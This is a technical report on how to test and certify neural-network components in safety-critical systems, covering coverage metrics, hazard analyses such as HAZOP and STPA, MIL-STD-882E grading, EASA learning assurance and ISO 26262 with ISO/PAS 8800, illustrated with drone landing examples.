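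Paul and colleagues, following a 2024 FAA roadmap, treat what the network learns from its training data as the counterpart of low-level requirements. If someone labels an image of a pad with the wrong position, the mistake is then similar to a wrong number in a requirements document, and reviewers need to look for it with similar care. But it is harder to find, because it is one label among 200,000, and its effect is harder to trace, because training may spread it over all the weights.

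Structural coverage fails in a different way. A simplified program for one unit of a network looks like this:

```
total := bias;
for each input: total := total + weight * input;
if total > 0 then output := total; else output := 0; end if;
```

The computer runs these lines for every unit in the network, so a single test image is enough to execute every statement. The total will almost certainly be positive for some units and negative for others, so the test covers both outcomes of the decision. The decision contains only one condition, so this is also enough for MC/DC. One photograph of a pad would therefore give the program the structural coverage required at level A, and the coverage would be much the same if random numbers replaced the trained weights.

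Code coverage is still worth measuring for the program that runs the network, since it can reveal code that no requirement calls for. However, it cannot help engineers decide when they have tested the network's behaviour enough, because the program treats the weights as data.

### One network, one assurance level

Aircraft makers have traditionally given the autopilot, the autothrottle and flight management separate computers that exchange little more than sensor and control data. Rushby explains in *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* that this arrangement contains a fault within the function where it occurs. Separation also saves work, because engineers can develop a function whose failure would be minor to a lower assurance level if it cannot disturb one whose failure would be catastrophic.

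Suppose the drone's makers also want to know when the pad is dirty. In the hand-specified version, they can put the dirt check in a separate routine and show that it cannot interfere with the position calculation. In the learned version, they might add a second output to the network. Some weights in the last layer would affect only the dirt output, but the earlier layers would affect both outputs. During training, a mistake in the dirt labels would change the weights in those shared layers and could make the position estimate less accurate.

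Designers then have no good argument for treating the dirt function as minor. The whole network and the dirt labels have to meet the assurance level required for the position function. Two separate networks would avoid this if they also run separately, but they need more computing power and training. Designers should consider this before adding a convenient extra output to a network that does something dangerous.

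### Retraining

When a programmer corrects a line of code, the team can trace which other parts use the result and focus new tests there. For machine learning, however, Carter and colleagues, in the Journal of System Safety, cite a well-known warning, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A toy example with a single unit shows why. The unit takes two inputs, *a* and *b*, and outputs 2.0*a* + 1.0*b*.

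| Image | *a* | *b* | Output before retraining | Output after retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The developers discover that the output for image B should be 2.4. They retrain on A and B until both outputs are right, which changes the weights to 2.4 and 0.6. The output for image A is unchanged, but the output for image C, which was not in the training data, has fallen from 1.0 to 0.6. If 1.0 was the right answer, the correction has introduced a new error that the developers would miss unless they also tested C.

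A real network has far more weights and shares them among far more images. Retraining may improve many of its other outputs or make some worse, and engineers cannot rule out a change in any of them by inspection. Test results for the old weights are therefore weak evidence about the new ones.

### Outputs that are accurate and still dangerous

Engineers normally say a component has failed if it does not meet its requirement. For a neural network, this definition misses some dangerous cases, because the examples or rewards that define a good output may not reflect what is safe. Smith and colleagues therefore propose four *hazard contribution modes*, which are ways that a learned component's output can help put the system into a hazardous state. The modes classify an output by two properties.

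One property is whether the output is *expected*, meaning consistent with the performance developers saw when they validated the network on the kinds of input the system requirements cover. An unexpected output is one that nobody anticipated or observed during validation.

The other is whether the output is *accurate*, meaning close to a reference value. The reference is the true answer in supervised learning and the action that earns the highest reward in reinforcement learning.

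| Mode | Example from Smith and colleagues |
| --- | --- |
| Expected and accurate | A car's network correctly measures the distance to a lane marking, but the marking is one that road workers have removed or replaced |
| Expected with error | On an ordinary road, errors in the sensors and in image processing make the lane boundary seem further away than it is, and the car crosses it |
| Unexpected and accurate | A drone's network banks left to avoid a collision, which earns the most reward, but the rules of the air require both aircraft to bank right |
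| Unexpected with error | A network misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background, and the car does not brake |

In the lane-marking example, traces of the old line are still visible, and the training data did not include such roads. The network accurately measures the distance to the old line, so it would pass a test that compared its output with a tape measurement. The car then steers by the wrong line and may enter the next lane. Training the network to measure distances more precisely would not help. It needs training images of roadworks, with labels that indicate which line to follow.

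In the collision-avoidance example, a network is trained by reinforcement learning with a reward that allows banking left. This avoids many collisions, but if another aircraft suddenly appears head-on and its pilot banks right, as the rules require, both aircraft turn to the same side and may collide. Banking left is still accurate by the only standard used in training, which is the reward. The mistake is in the reward itself, so a tester who checks whether the network maximises it will find nothing wrong.

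Smith and colleagues expect developers to handle the two expected modes mainly through prevention, for example by adding known dangerous conditions to the training data and penalising them in training. Handling the two unexpected modes depends more on detection and recovery during operation. This affects the test scope because engineers can't write a test for a condition nobody has thought of, but they can test the component meant to catch a bad output, whatever caused it.

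The line between expected and unexpected is not firm. Once an engineer has thought of a pedestrian in dark clothes, the requirements and test images can reasonably include one, and the example moves to another row. Smith and colleagues describe their categories as a guide to thinking about causes, not a complete list. The categories are most useful as a reminder to check whether each output could be dangerous even when it is correct.

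### Passing the test and missing the pad

An accuracy requirement and a safety threshold are separate limits, and the requirement may not be the stricter one. In this invented example, a drone 2 metres wide lands on a pad 4 metres wide. Part of the drone hangs over the edge if the drone's centre is more than 1.0 metre from the middle of the pad, so the safety threshold is 1.0 metre. The requirement allows an error of up to 1.5 metres, perhaps because an earlier drone landed on a larger pad. The developers call an output accurate if its error is at most 0.5 metres.

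| Error | Accurate (up to 0.5 m) | Meets the requirement (up to 1.5 m) | Safe (up to 1.0 m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 m | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.8 m | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1.2 m | No | Yes | No |
| 1.8 m | No | No | No |

The error of 1.2 metres is the dangerous one because it passes the test but leaves the drone over the edge. Testing more images would only produce more passes, so the engineers have to lower the limit in the requirement to 1.0 metre or less.

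The developers may have to lower the threshold further. If the wind can push the drone 0.3 metres off course while it descends, only 0.7 metres remain for the network's error. On a smaller pad with a threshold of 0.4 metres, a network with an error of 0.45 metres would be accurate by the developers' standard but still unsafe. Smith and colleagues say more generally that engineers should derive the threshold from the limits of the whole system and then assign a share of it to the learned component.

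The same mismatch can occur with hand-specified code. It matters more for a network because errors of many sizes are part of its normal behaviour, and because developers choose between networks using a score that may not take the threshold into account. Suppose one network is wrong by 0.9 metres on every image, and another is wrong by 0.2 metres on 95% of images and by 2 metres on the other 5%. The first has a mean squared error of 0.81, and the second 0.95 × 0.04 + 0.05 × 4, or about 0.24. The second network therefore scores better under a training procedure that minimises mean squared error, although its error exceeds the 1.0-metre threshold on 5% of images and the first network's never does.

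### What enters the test scope

The score that the training procedure minimises is called the *loss function*. In reinforcement learning, the reward has the same role. Nobody installs the loss function on the drone, but it helps determine where the drone lands, so it belongs in the test scope. The same is true of several other things that an assessment of hand-specified code would not include:

- the training data and test data
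- the preprocessing of the images
- the filter that decides which images the network receives
- the loss function or reward
- the training process and its settings
- the exact version of the network that runs on the drone

Paul and colleagues want one dataset for development and another, logically independent one for the final check before certification. If the developers know the images in the final check, they may produce a network that does well on those images and badly elsewhere. Both datasets must still represent the same operating conditions. Separating the files is therefore not enough if both datasets came from the same sunny week at the same landing site.

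Preprocessing has to be identical in training, testing and operation. If the developers train the network on brightened images and the drone's software brightens its images a little less, the test results may no longer apply. Paul and colleagues assign the verification of preprocessing to the component that supplies the images, so engineers need to make sure that neither team leaves it to the other.

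Paul and colleagues do not specify how the input filter should decide that a complex input, such as an image, is too unlike the training data. Without a definition of "too unlike", a tester can measure how often the filter blocks a chosen set of images, but cannot tell whether it blocks the right ones.

Developers also change a network after training. They may remove weights that contribute little (pruning), and they must convert the network into a form the drone's computer can run. Paul and colleagues therefore require two checks, one after training, pruning and optimisation, and another once the network is installed on the target computer or a suitable substitute.

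Carter and colleagues propose a *data hazard assessment*, in which engineers take each feature or source of the data and ask what would happen to the network, and then to the system, if it were missing or wrong. They suggest using an FMEA, with data in place of mechanical parts. As an example of the format, they reproduce part of CV-HAZOP, a catalogue in which computer-vision experts recorded 1,469 ways that a scene, a camera or an algorithm can cause problems.

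Carter and colleagues want the assessment done before anyone collects data, so that the dangerous conditions determine which images to collect. For the drone, the engineers might find that glare on a wet pad can hide its border, and have someone photograph wet pads in low sun. If they can't get enough images, they can generate artificial ones or add a requirement to another part of the system. The engineers should report any remaining gaps to the certification authority. Carter and colleagues offer this as a proposal for discussion and don't show that it reduces accidents, but discovering a missing condition on a worksheet costs much less than discovering it after training.

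### HAZOP for data and training

The catalogue takes its name from the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which the chemical industry has used for about 50 years. A team of experts divides a plant into parts called nodes. For each node, they combine an attribute such as flow with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "early". For "no flow", they ask what could stop the flow, what would happen then and how to prevent it.

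*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, a 2022 workshop paper by Qi, Conmy and colleagues, presents a version of HAZOP for machine learning called HILLS. It examines the system at three levels: the complete system, the development and deployment of the network, and the layers inside the network. The team redefined some of the old guide words, so that "less" means too little data instead of too little fluid. They also added "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "incapable" (for data that people cannot label) and "perturbed" (for data that an attacker has altered).

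They tried the method on an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and a network to find its dock. Some of their results are:

| Level | Node | Deviation | Possible effect | Suggested remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System | Data from camera to network | No action | The vehicle moves erratically | Add acoustic guidance |
| Development | Labelling | Wrong label | Low accuracy | Check the labels against the true answers |
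| Development | Preprocessing | Only part of the data cleaned | Values outside the correct range | Check the range of values |
| Development | Training settings | Wrong setting | An unsuitable network | Check the settings |
| Inside the network | Feature extraction | Wrong extraction | Loss of information from the image | Change the layer that condenses the image |

Qi and colleagues call the effects at the two lower levels *latent hazards*, because a wrong label can't damage the vehicle until it affects a command. To connect the levels, they look for matching guide words. "No localisation" in the network's output, for example, might explain "no action" in the vehicle. They concede that matching works only in the ideal case, because different experts may choose different words for the same problem. They also sketch a probability model of the connections, but its numbers are only illustrative.

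The development level seems the most useful of the three for deciding what to test, because it treats labelling and preprocessing as separate items, each with its own possible errors and checks. The remedies need to be more specific, since "check the settings" does not specify what a tester should accept. Qi and colleagues also allow a team to skip the analysis of the layers if it can deal with every hazard at the higher levels, which would save considerable effort.

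### STPA for developers as well as pilots

In STPA, analysts normally draw the control structure of a system in operation. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine learning. According to its table, only two of them included the development process in the control structure. Analysts who model only operation can find that a network withholds a braking command, but the cause may be a decision a developer made a year earlier.

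DeepSTPA, a version of STPA, adds the developers to the diagram as controllers. Choosing a reward function or a training setting then counts as a control action, and analysts can ask how that choice might be unsafe. DeepSTPA also represents the layers inside the network as a chain of smaller components.

Qi and colleagues tried it on an emergency braking system for cars, in which a network trained by reinforcement learning decides when to brake. Ordinary STPA finds the unsafe control action "the network does not provide the correct signal". DeepSTPA adds others that could lie behind it:

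- The developer designs an incomplete reward function.
- The developer chooses a wrong training setting.
- A layer examines the image in steps that are too large and extracts too little information.

An incomplete reward function can create a hazard on the road. A developer might penalise collisions with whatever is in front of the car but leave out a secondary goal, such as not braking without a reason. The trained network could then brake hard at a shadow and cause a rear-end collision. Testers can check for this by reviewing the reward function against the list of hazards and by running closed-loop tests with shadows and following traffic.

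Qi and colleagues rate DeepSTPA as comprehensive and ordinary STPA as partial in finding hazards and causes, but they rate DeepSTPA as slower, more expensive and more difficult. Their rating of its benefits is not strong evidence, because they developed the method and an analysis that includes more control actions will list more unsafe ones. They did not show that the extra findings matched problems in a real vehicle.

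Some of the results are also too general to test. One cause is that the network's "generalisation ability is inadequate", and one resulting safety requirement is data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training examples). Both points would be sensible for almost any network. Adding the developers to the control structure looks worth the effort for a serious hazard. The case for analysing every layer is weaker, because an engineer who suspects that a layer loses information still has to test the network's output to see whether the loss matters.

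### Overarching Properties

These analyses produce lists of possible problems, but a certification authority also needs an argument that the lists and the tests add up to a safe component. Since a network can't meet all the objectives of DO-178C, the FAA and NASA are considering a more general basis for such arguments, called the *Overarching Properties*. There are three of them:

- *Intent* means that the defined intended behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the behaviour that people want.
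- *Correctness* means that the implementation does what the defined intended behaviour requires, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- *Innocuity* means that any part of the implementation that the defined intended behaviour does not require has no unacceptable impact.

For the hand-specified pad finder, intent would fail if nobody had written down what to do when snow covers a corner. Correctness would fail if the code miscalculated the position. Innocuity would fail if a programmer had left in a test routine that could send a fixed position to the control law during a real landing. Engineers can find such a routine because no requirement leads to it and the tests never run it. They can then delete it or show that it cannot run in flight.

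Paul and colleagues adapt all three properties to a component made of an input filter and a trained network. Their argument for intent covers the requirements and the development data, which must suit the operating conditions and contain no incorrect or malicious samples. Their argument for correctness covers the training process, the independent test data and the installed version. Most of the new items in the test scope therefore become conditions that someone has to support with evidence.

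Innocuity is harder because a network has no separate routine to find and delete. Engineers can't always identify parts of a network and trace them to requirements, so they can't identify the parts that no requirement calls for either. Paul and colleagues therefore approach the problem from the effects:

1. Engineers identify every behaviour of the component that could contribute to an unacceptable impact on the system, and count each one as a failure condition.
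2. They write a requirement to mitigate each failure condition, either on the component itself or on a component downstream that receives its output.
3. If every such behaviour has a mitigation, no part of the network can cause an unacceptable impact, whatever that part does.

Wrong answers on ordinary images must be handled downstream. The component can't detect these errors itself, because it has only what it learned from the training data. Another component may be able to detect them, for example by comparing several sources, as the flight management system in the runway case does with its three inputs. A requirement on the pad finder alone would have to be that it is never wrong, which no developer could satisfy.

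The argument is logically sound, but it depends heavily on the word "every" in the first step. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to prove mathematically that engineers have identified all the failure conditions of such a system in the real world. Their method replaces an unanswerable question about the inside of the network with one about the completeness of the hazard assessment, which people can at least review and correct. That is an improvement, but a hazard missing from the worksheet now undermines the safety argument as well as the test plan. The argument also requires only that suitable downstream requirements exist; a separate process must verify that the downstream component meets them.

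### Networks that do have a full specification

Some networks do have a specification, because engineers train them to imitate something that already gives the right answer for every input. The best-known case is the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, for which researchers replaced lookup tables of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 small networks that take up about 3 megabytes. The tables specify which manoeuvre to advise in each situation, so the networks' specification is more than a set of examples.

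This lets a tester choose any situation, look up the right answer and compare it with the network's output, without paying anyone to label data. The tester can also choose situations based on the hazard, such as fast aircraft at short range, rather than on which images are available.

However, it does not restore the other assumptions. Clavière and colleagues observe that training does not guarantee a correct network even when the specification is complete, and that it may be impossible to prove that the network matches the specification exactly, because it does not. The weights still have no links to requirements, very few tests are enough to reach full coverage of the program, and retraining can change any output.

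An exact match may not be the right goal. Clavière and colleagues report that the networks alert the drone earlier than the tables do. If so, this difference may be an improvement, but a test for equality would reject it. Engineers therefore still need to know which differences could lead to a collision, and for that they need the safety threshold and tests or proofs of the whole system. They should use a full specification wherever they have one, but it defines the right output without defining how far the network may safely depart from it.

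### The two scopes side by side

The table compares the test scope for the two versions of the drone's pad finder, on the assumption that the learned version has no complete specification.

| Question | Hand-specified pad finder | Learned pad finder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How severe is a wrong position? | Depends on the effect on the drone and on people | The same |
| What defines the right output? | Written rules for all images | Labelled examples, a few written rules and a limit on error |
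| What has to be checked? | Requirements, code and the installed program | Requirements, data, labels, preprocessing, filter, loss function, training process, the program that runs the network and the installed version |
| Which behaviours matter? | Departures from the requirements, and unsafe requirements | The same, plus wrong answers on ordinary images and accurate answers that are unsafe in context |
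| Which conditions need tests? | Normal and abnormal inputs for each requirement | The same where requirements exist, plus dangerous conditions that the data may represent poorly |
| What does full structural coverage show? | That the tests have exercised the logic of the pad finder | That the tests have exercised the program that runs the network, but not what the network has learned |
| Can a minor function have a lower level? | Yes, if it cannot disturb the position calculation | Not if it shares the network |
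| How do engineers deal with parts that nobody asked for? | Find them, then remove them or show that they are harmless | Mitigate every known harmful behaviour, in the component or downstream |
| What can a small correction affect? | The changed code and whatever depends on it | Potentially every output |

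## Setting the depth of testing for each component

Once engineers know which components to test, they must decide how much evidence each one needs. DO-178C grades airborne software only by how severe the effects of a failure would be. Other schemes also consider how much control the component has, how often a dangerous situation arises, or whether anyone knows how to verify that kind of technology. Engineers designed the older schemes for hand-written code, so a grade can require tasks that nobody can perform on a neural network.

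### Severity and control

The US armed forces grade software with the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E. Engineers start with the worst credible accident and put it in one of four severity categories:

- *Catastrophic* covers a death or a permanent total disability.
- *Critical* covers a permanent partial disability, or injuries that put at least three people in hospital.
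- *Marginal* covers an injury that costs someone at least one day of work.
- *Negligible* covers anything less.

Each category also has limits for financial and environmental damage. The category names have different meanings in civil aviation. A single bystander's death counts as catastrophic here, while the FAA normally reserves that word for accidents with multiple deaths.

Engineers then choose a *software control category*, which describes how directly the software can cause the accident and what could prevent it. Severity and control category together determine the *software criticality index*, with a lower index meaning stricter treatment.

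| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware, and nothing else can detect a problem and step in | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to step in, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
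| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that something else must complete, or supplies information for critical decisions, with redundant, independent safeguards for each hazardous condition | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | Supplies safety-related information, but the operator does not have to act to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls safety-related hardware nor supplies safety-related information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

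The index determines the *level of rigour*, which is the set of tasks that the project has to complete:

| Index | What engineers analyse | Testing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code | In-depth safety-specific testing |
| 2 | Requirements, architecture and design | In-depth safety-specific testing |
| 3 | Requirements and architecture | In-depth safety-specific testing |
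| 4 | Nothing further | Safety-specific testing |
| 5 | Nothing further | None specific to safety |

If a project leaves the tasks for index 1 incomplete, engineers have to record the software's contribution to the system's risk as high. The programme manager must then either pay for the missing work or prepare a formal case for accepting the risk. Accepting the risk allows a project to go ahead even when a task is impossible, but it doesn't reduce the risk.

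### One network, graded twice

A hypothetical delivery drone has a camera that points straight down. A network examines each image and decides whether the ground below is clear of people. If it wrongly decides that the ground is clear, the drone can land on someone and kill them, so the severity is catastrophic.

In one version, the drone descends as soon as the network gives a "clear" result. Nobody is watching, and no other sensor detects people. This puts the network in control category 1, and the matrix gives it an index of 1. The project team has to analyse the network's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth.

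In another version, the same network displays "clear" or "not clear" to a remote operator. The operator also sees the video and has to hold down a button to make the drone descend, and a separate heat sensor stops the descent if it detects a warm body. If the engineers can show that these safeguards are independent, the network belongs in category 3 and its index is 2. The weights are identical in both versions, but the project no longer has to analyse the code.

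Including an operator in the design is not enough to justify the lower index. Suppose there is no heat sensor, and the video is so poor that the operator must rely on the network's label alone and react as soon as it changes. The network is then in category 2, and its index is 1 again. The operator might also stop looking at the video after 500 correct labels. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) warns in a conference paper that operators may trust an AI system too much or too little, and that having a human in the loop does not solve this problem by itself.

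The change from index 1 to index 2 also matters less for a network than for ordinary software. It removes the code analysis, which would have revealed little about what the network has learned. Reviewers can do only part of the remaining design analysis, because they can check the training settings and the arrangement of layers but not the weights. The testing task has the same name at indices 1, 2 and 3, so the index does not determine how much testing is enough for a component whose safety evidence comes mostly from testing.

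*Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) notes that the military standard does little to define specific measures for each degree of risk, and proposes borrowing from the car industry's standard.

### The Navy's questions for learned functions

Two US Navy engineering centres tried the military scheme on machine learning. In *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021) applied it to an invented system in which two robots walk to a recipient and deliver hazardous packages at the same time. A neural network recognises the recipient and steers each robot for the last part of the route. Other learned functions plan the mission and synchronise the robots. Delivery to the wrong person counts as catastrophic.

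Severity, control category and index come out the same whether or not a function contains machine learning. However, Nagy and Sivapragasam conclude that completing the full set of tasks for a learned function would probably be impossible at index 1, where code-level analysis normally includes MC/DC or an equivalent. They therefore advise projects to reduce the function's control until it reaches category 3, the best available for software that controls hazardous hardware or supplies safety-critical information.

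They also add three steps to the functional hazard assessment. In the first, engineers decide whether a function is an "AI type". A function scores one point if its developers built it from approximations, such as simulated data, and another if they used only a sample of the cases that can occur. One point is enough to classify it as an AI type. This definition depends on how developers built the function, which avoids arguments about whether a simple statistical model deserves to be called AI.

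In the second step, the developers have to explain why conventional code would not do. Nagy and Sivapragasam ask why anyone would use machine learning if all the inputs and outputs were already known. Judging by the collision-avoidance networks, one answer may be that a network can save memory. Even so, the question is worth asking before a project adopts a component that is hard to verify.

In the third step, the developers justify the function's autonomy. They document whether a person or conventional equipment could check its output. If neither could, they describe the function's expected success rate, the source of its training data and whether an outside reviewer will examine them.

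At the next level down, Nagy and Sivapragasam propose new tasks in the form of questions about the function's inputs and training data. Suppose the drone's network also receives a height reading, and the message that carries it sometimes freezes. Their questions about corrupted interfaces would then run roughly as follows:

1. Does the network need extra training to cope with frozen readings?
2. If so, how does this change the make-up of the training data?
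3. Will the developers use these cases when they choose between candidate algorithms?
4. How many more examples do they need?
5. Can they find or create enough of them?
6. How confident are they that the examples resemble real frozen readings?

Other questions are whether the training data come from one source or several, and whether they match the inputs the function will receive in service.

These questions would probably uncover problems that a code review would miss, such as a reading frozen at a valid value. They are less useful for judging whether the work is finished, because most require an explanation and none sets a limit on errors. Developers could answer all six and still have a poor network. The trial was also limited, because the robots were fictional, the team was still building the software, and the published example was a simple statistical classifier, not a neural network.

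The US Air Force faces the same difficulty as the Navy. Its *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022) warns aircraft programmes that learned functions typically do not meet all of its verification criteria for software. Programmes that use them for safety-critical functions may need special architectures and tailored criteria.

The Department of Defense does not appear to have issued a new edition that would close the gap. NDIA's *Technical Working Group (TWG) Gap and Priority Assessment of MIL-STD-882E*, a 2024 slide deck, reports that reviewers found 62 gaps in the standard and that revision F could follow if the responsible bodies approved it, with revision G after that. Document Center's *MIL-STD-882 System Safety* lists revision E with one set of changes as the current version. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* dates that edition to 27 September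 2023.

### EASA's objectives for learning

EASA wrote new objectives for learned components rather than adding questions to an existing list. They appear in Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. Applicants can use the paper to prepare for approval, though it is not law.

EASA's central idea is *learning assurance*. It extends development assurance to the data and the training process, where engineers also have to look for errors, and it requires them to show that the network performs well enough on inputs it has not seen before. The objectives include these:

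- The applicant keeps separate datasets for training, validation and testing.
- The applicant gives *generalisation bounds*, which limit how much worse the network may perform on new inputs than on the data used to develop it, and checks them on the test data.
- The applicant verifies that the network is stable across all its operating conditions, and robust in adverse ones.
- The applicant shows that converting the network for the aircraft's computer has not spoiled any of these properties.

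The depth of the work depends on the assurance level of the item that contains the network. For each objective, EASA specifies by level whether the applicant should satisfy it with independence (someone other than the developer checks the work), should satisfy it without independence, or may choose whether to satisfy it. If a network's failure would be minor, the applicant can therefore skip some objectives that would apply to a network whose failure would be more dangerous.

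A second scale, the *AI level*, describes how people and the system share the work. At level 1 the system assists a person, and at level 2 they work as a team. Moving up this scale adds objectives, many of them about communication and shared awareness. The two scales are largely independent. EASA says that a system at the lowest AI level, which only helps a person perceive a situation, can still be safety-critical. In the military matrix, a smaller role for the software can offset a worse accident, but under EASA's scheme, giving advice instead of commands does not by itself lower the assurance level.

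At first, EASA will not accept learned components that contain items at level A or B, the two highest levels for airborne equipment. EASA says this is because there is little experience with the objectives, and there is not yet an accepted way to meet some of the hardest ones at high levels. For air traffic management, it also excludes the software level that its table places alongside level C. Applicants may not lower the assurance level of any item inside the learned component.

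The runway alignment system from the earlier sections would fail this first check because Paul and colleagues assigned its network level A. Collecting more runway images would not help. The designers would have to give the network a less critical job or wait for EASA to change the rule.

Below the limit, applicants still have to work out how to meet many of the objectives. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that there are no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods to use. An applicant may know that it must provide a generalisation bound but not know which calculation EASA will accept.

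### Where the aviation rules stand in late 2026

EASA has begun to turn its guidance into rules but has not finished. On 10 November 2025, it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The proposal responds to the European Union's AI Act, and EASA describes it as a general framework that could later extend to other areas of aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the framework to the rules for each area. EASA's September 2026 conference paper lists the first proposal among the agency's recent work but does not mention a second.

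On 3 June 2026, EASA published a draft of Issue 3 of the concept paper and invited comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft covers reinforcement learning, systems that reason from explicit knowledge, and advanced automation, in which the person responsible may be elsewhere or absent altogether. Unlike Issue 2, it offers guidance for engineers who want a network to learn a control law by trial and error.

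SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, are jointly writing an industry standard, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. It adds a layer between the standards for whole aircraft systems and those for software and hardware, in which engineers manage the data, design and train the network, and verify the result. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B.

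SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publishing the standard, but EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the page of the responsible working group, still lists it as a draft and now gives 31 December 2026. A study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027. The delay also affects regulation, since Bezzecchi and colleagues say EASA was already worried that the standard would not arrive in time to support its rulemaking.

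### General industry and road vehicles

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, starts instead with the question of whether suitable methods exist. It has two scales.

The *usage level* describes the AI's role. At A1, the AI is part of a safety-related system and can make decisions automatically. At A2, it is also part of such a system but cannot make decisions automatically, for example because it only supports diagnosis. B1 and B2 differ in the same way but apply to AI that people use during development. At C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. At D, it is separated well enough to have no effect.

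The *technology class* describes how well engineers can verify the AI:

- Class I covers technology that they can develop and review under existing safety standards.
- Class II covers technology for which the existing standards are not enough, but for which they can identify additional methods that give it the necessary properties.
- Class III covers technology for which they cannot identify such methods.

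The drone's network would be at A1 when it starts the descent itself and at A2 when it only advises. It would be in class II if its makers could name a convincing set of extra methods, and otherwise in class III. These scales are used alongside the safety integrity levels that industrial engineers already use to set the required reliability. Unlike a severity grade, they include the possibility that no known methods would be enough. ISO and IEC have been working on a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to develop this guidance into requirements.

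Car makers use ISO 26262, which grades a hazard on three scales. Severity runs up to S3, for life-threatening or fatal injuries. Exposure runs up to E4, for situations that make up more than a tenth of driving time. Controllability runs up to C3, where fewer than 90% of drivers or other people involved could avoid the harm. The three ratings determine an *automotive safety integrity level*, or ASIL, from A to D, with D the strictest. Hazards below ASIL A need only ordinary quality management.

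A lane-keeping network that steers a car out of its lane on a motorway could cause a fatal crash (S3), and motorway driving is common (E4). If the steering motor is too strong for most drivers to resist, the controllability rating is C3, which gives ASIL D. If the makers limit the motor's force so that at least 90% of drivers could correct the steering, the rating falls to C2 and the result to ASIL C. The engineers need evidence from real drivers to claim C2, because a distracted driver may react too late even to a gentle pull.

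ISO/PAS 8800, which followed in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It keeps the ASILs but changes the work they require. Engineers derive safety requirements for the learned component from those for the vehicle, manage its data throughout its life, and look for errors that occur even when nothing is broken. They then use the evidence to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

| Scheme | What decides the grade | Does advising instead of commanding lower it? | What changes for a learned component |
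| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIL-STD-882E | Severity and control category | Sometimes, depending on safeguards and on what the operator must do | Nothing official yet, although Nagy and Sivapragasam propose extra questions |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Severity, through the assurance level | Not by itself | Objectives for data and training, and no level A or B at first |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Usage level and technology class | It changes the usage level | Extra methods for class II, and no recommended route for class III |
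| ISO 26262 with ISO/PAS 8800 | Severity, exposure and controllability | Yes, if drivers can avoid the harm | Requirements for data and AI errors, and a safety argument |

### Process tasks or measured performance

Regulators disagree about what a high grade should require. They could ask for more work on the development process or for better measured performance from the finished network. Bezzecchi and two colleagues report that the FAA objects to ARP6983/ED-324's emphasis on development processes and would rather evaluate the network that goes into the aircraft. The three work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, all of which would benefit if regulators agreed on one approach.

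The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for six characteristics of the network and then show that the installed system meets them. EASA's concept paper already contains objectives on similar matters:

| Characteristic the FAA wants | What it means | A similar EASA objective |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precision | How closely the output matches the expected output in the data | Evaluate the network on the test data |
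| Behaviour | What the network does inside and outside its operating conditions | Verify it against its requirements, and monitor whether inputs are within bounds |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error on new inputs | Provide and check generalisation bounds |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the calculated output is | Give an indication of confidence in the output |
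| Sensitivity | How much a change in the input alters the output | Verify the network's stability |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid input values | Confirm that the datasets suit the operating conditions |

Both regulators want measurements, and the FAA also asks applicants to describe the data and training. This overlap suggests that their disagreement is narrower than it first seems. They differ over which evidence should be decisive when a network has a good development record but mediocre results, or the reverse.

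One reason to grade by severity and prescribe tasks is that engineers know how bad an accident would be before they have a network to measure, and they need to plan the data collection and reviews by then. Process checks can also find errors that tests miss. Suppose the people who label the drone's images mark every umbrella as "no person" because they can't see the person underneath. If the same people label the test data, the test will count the network's identical mistake as correct, and the drone may land on someone under an umbrella. A reviewer who reads the labelling instructions might notice the error.

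Likewise, only a record of how the developers kept the datasets apart can show that they did not tune the network on the test images.

One reason to measure a network's performance is that the same process can produce different networks. Two teams could satisfy every objective on the list, yet one network might miss 1 person in 1,000 at dusk and the other 1 in 50. Even a single team will get networks with different errors if it trains twice from different random starting weights. Many of the tasks for hand-written code examine the code itself, but most of those for a network concern things around it, such as labels and settings, and getting these right does not guarantee that the network will perform well.

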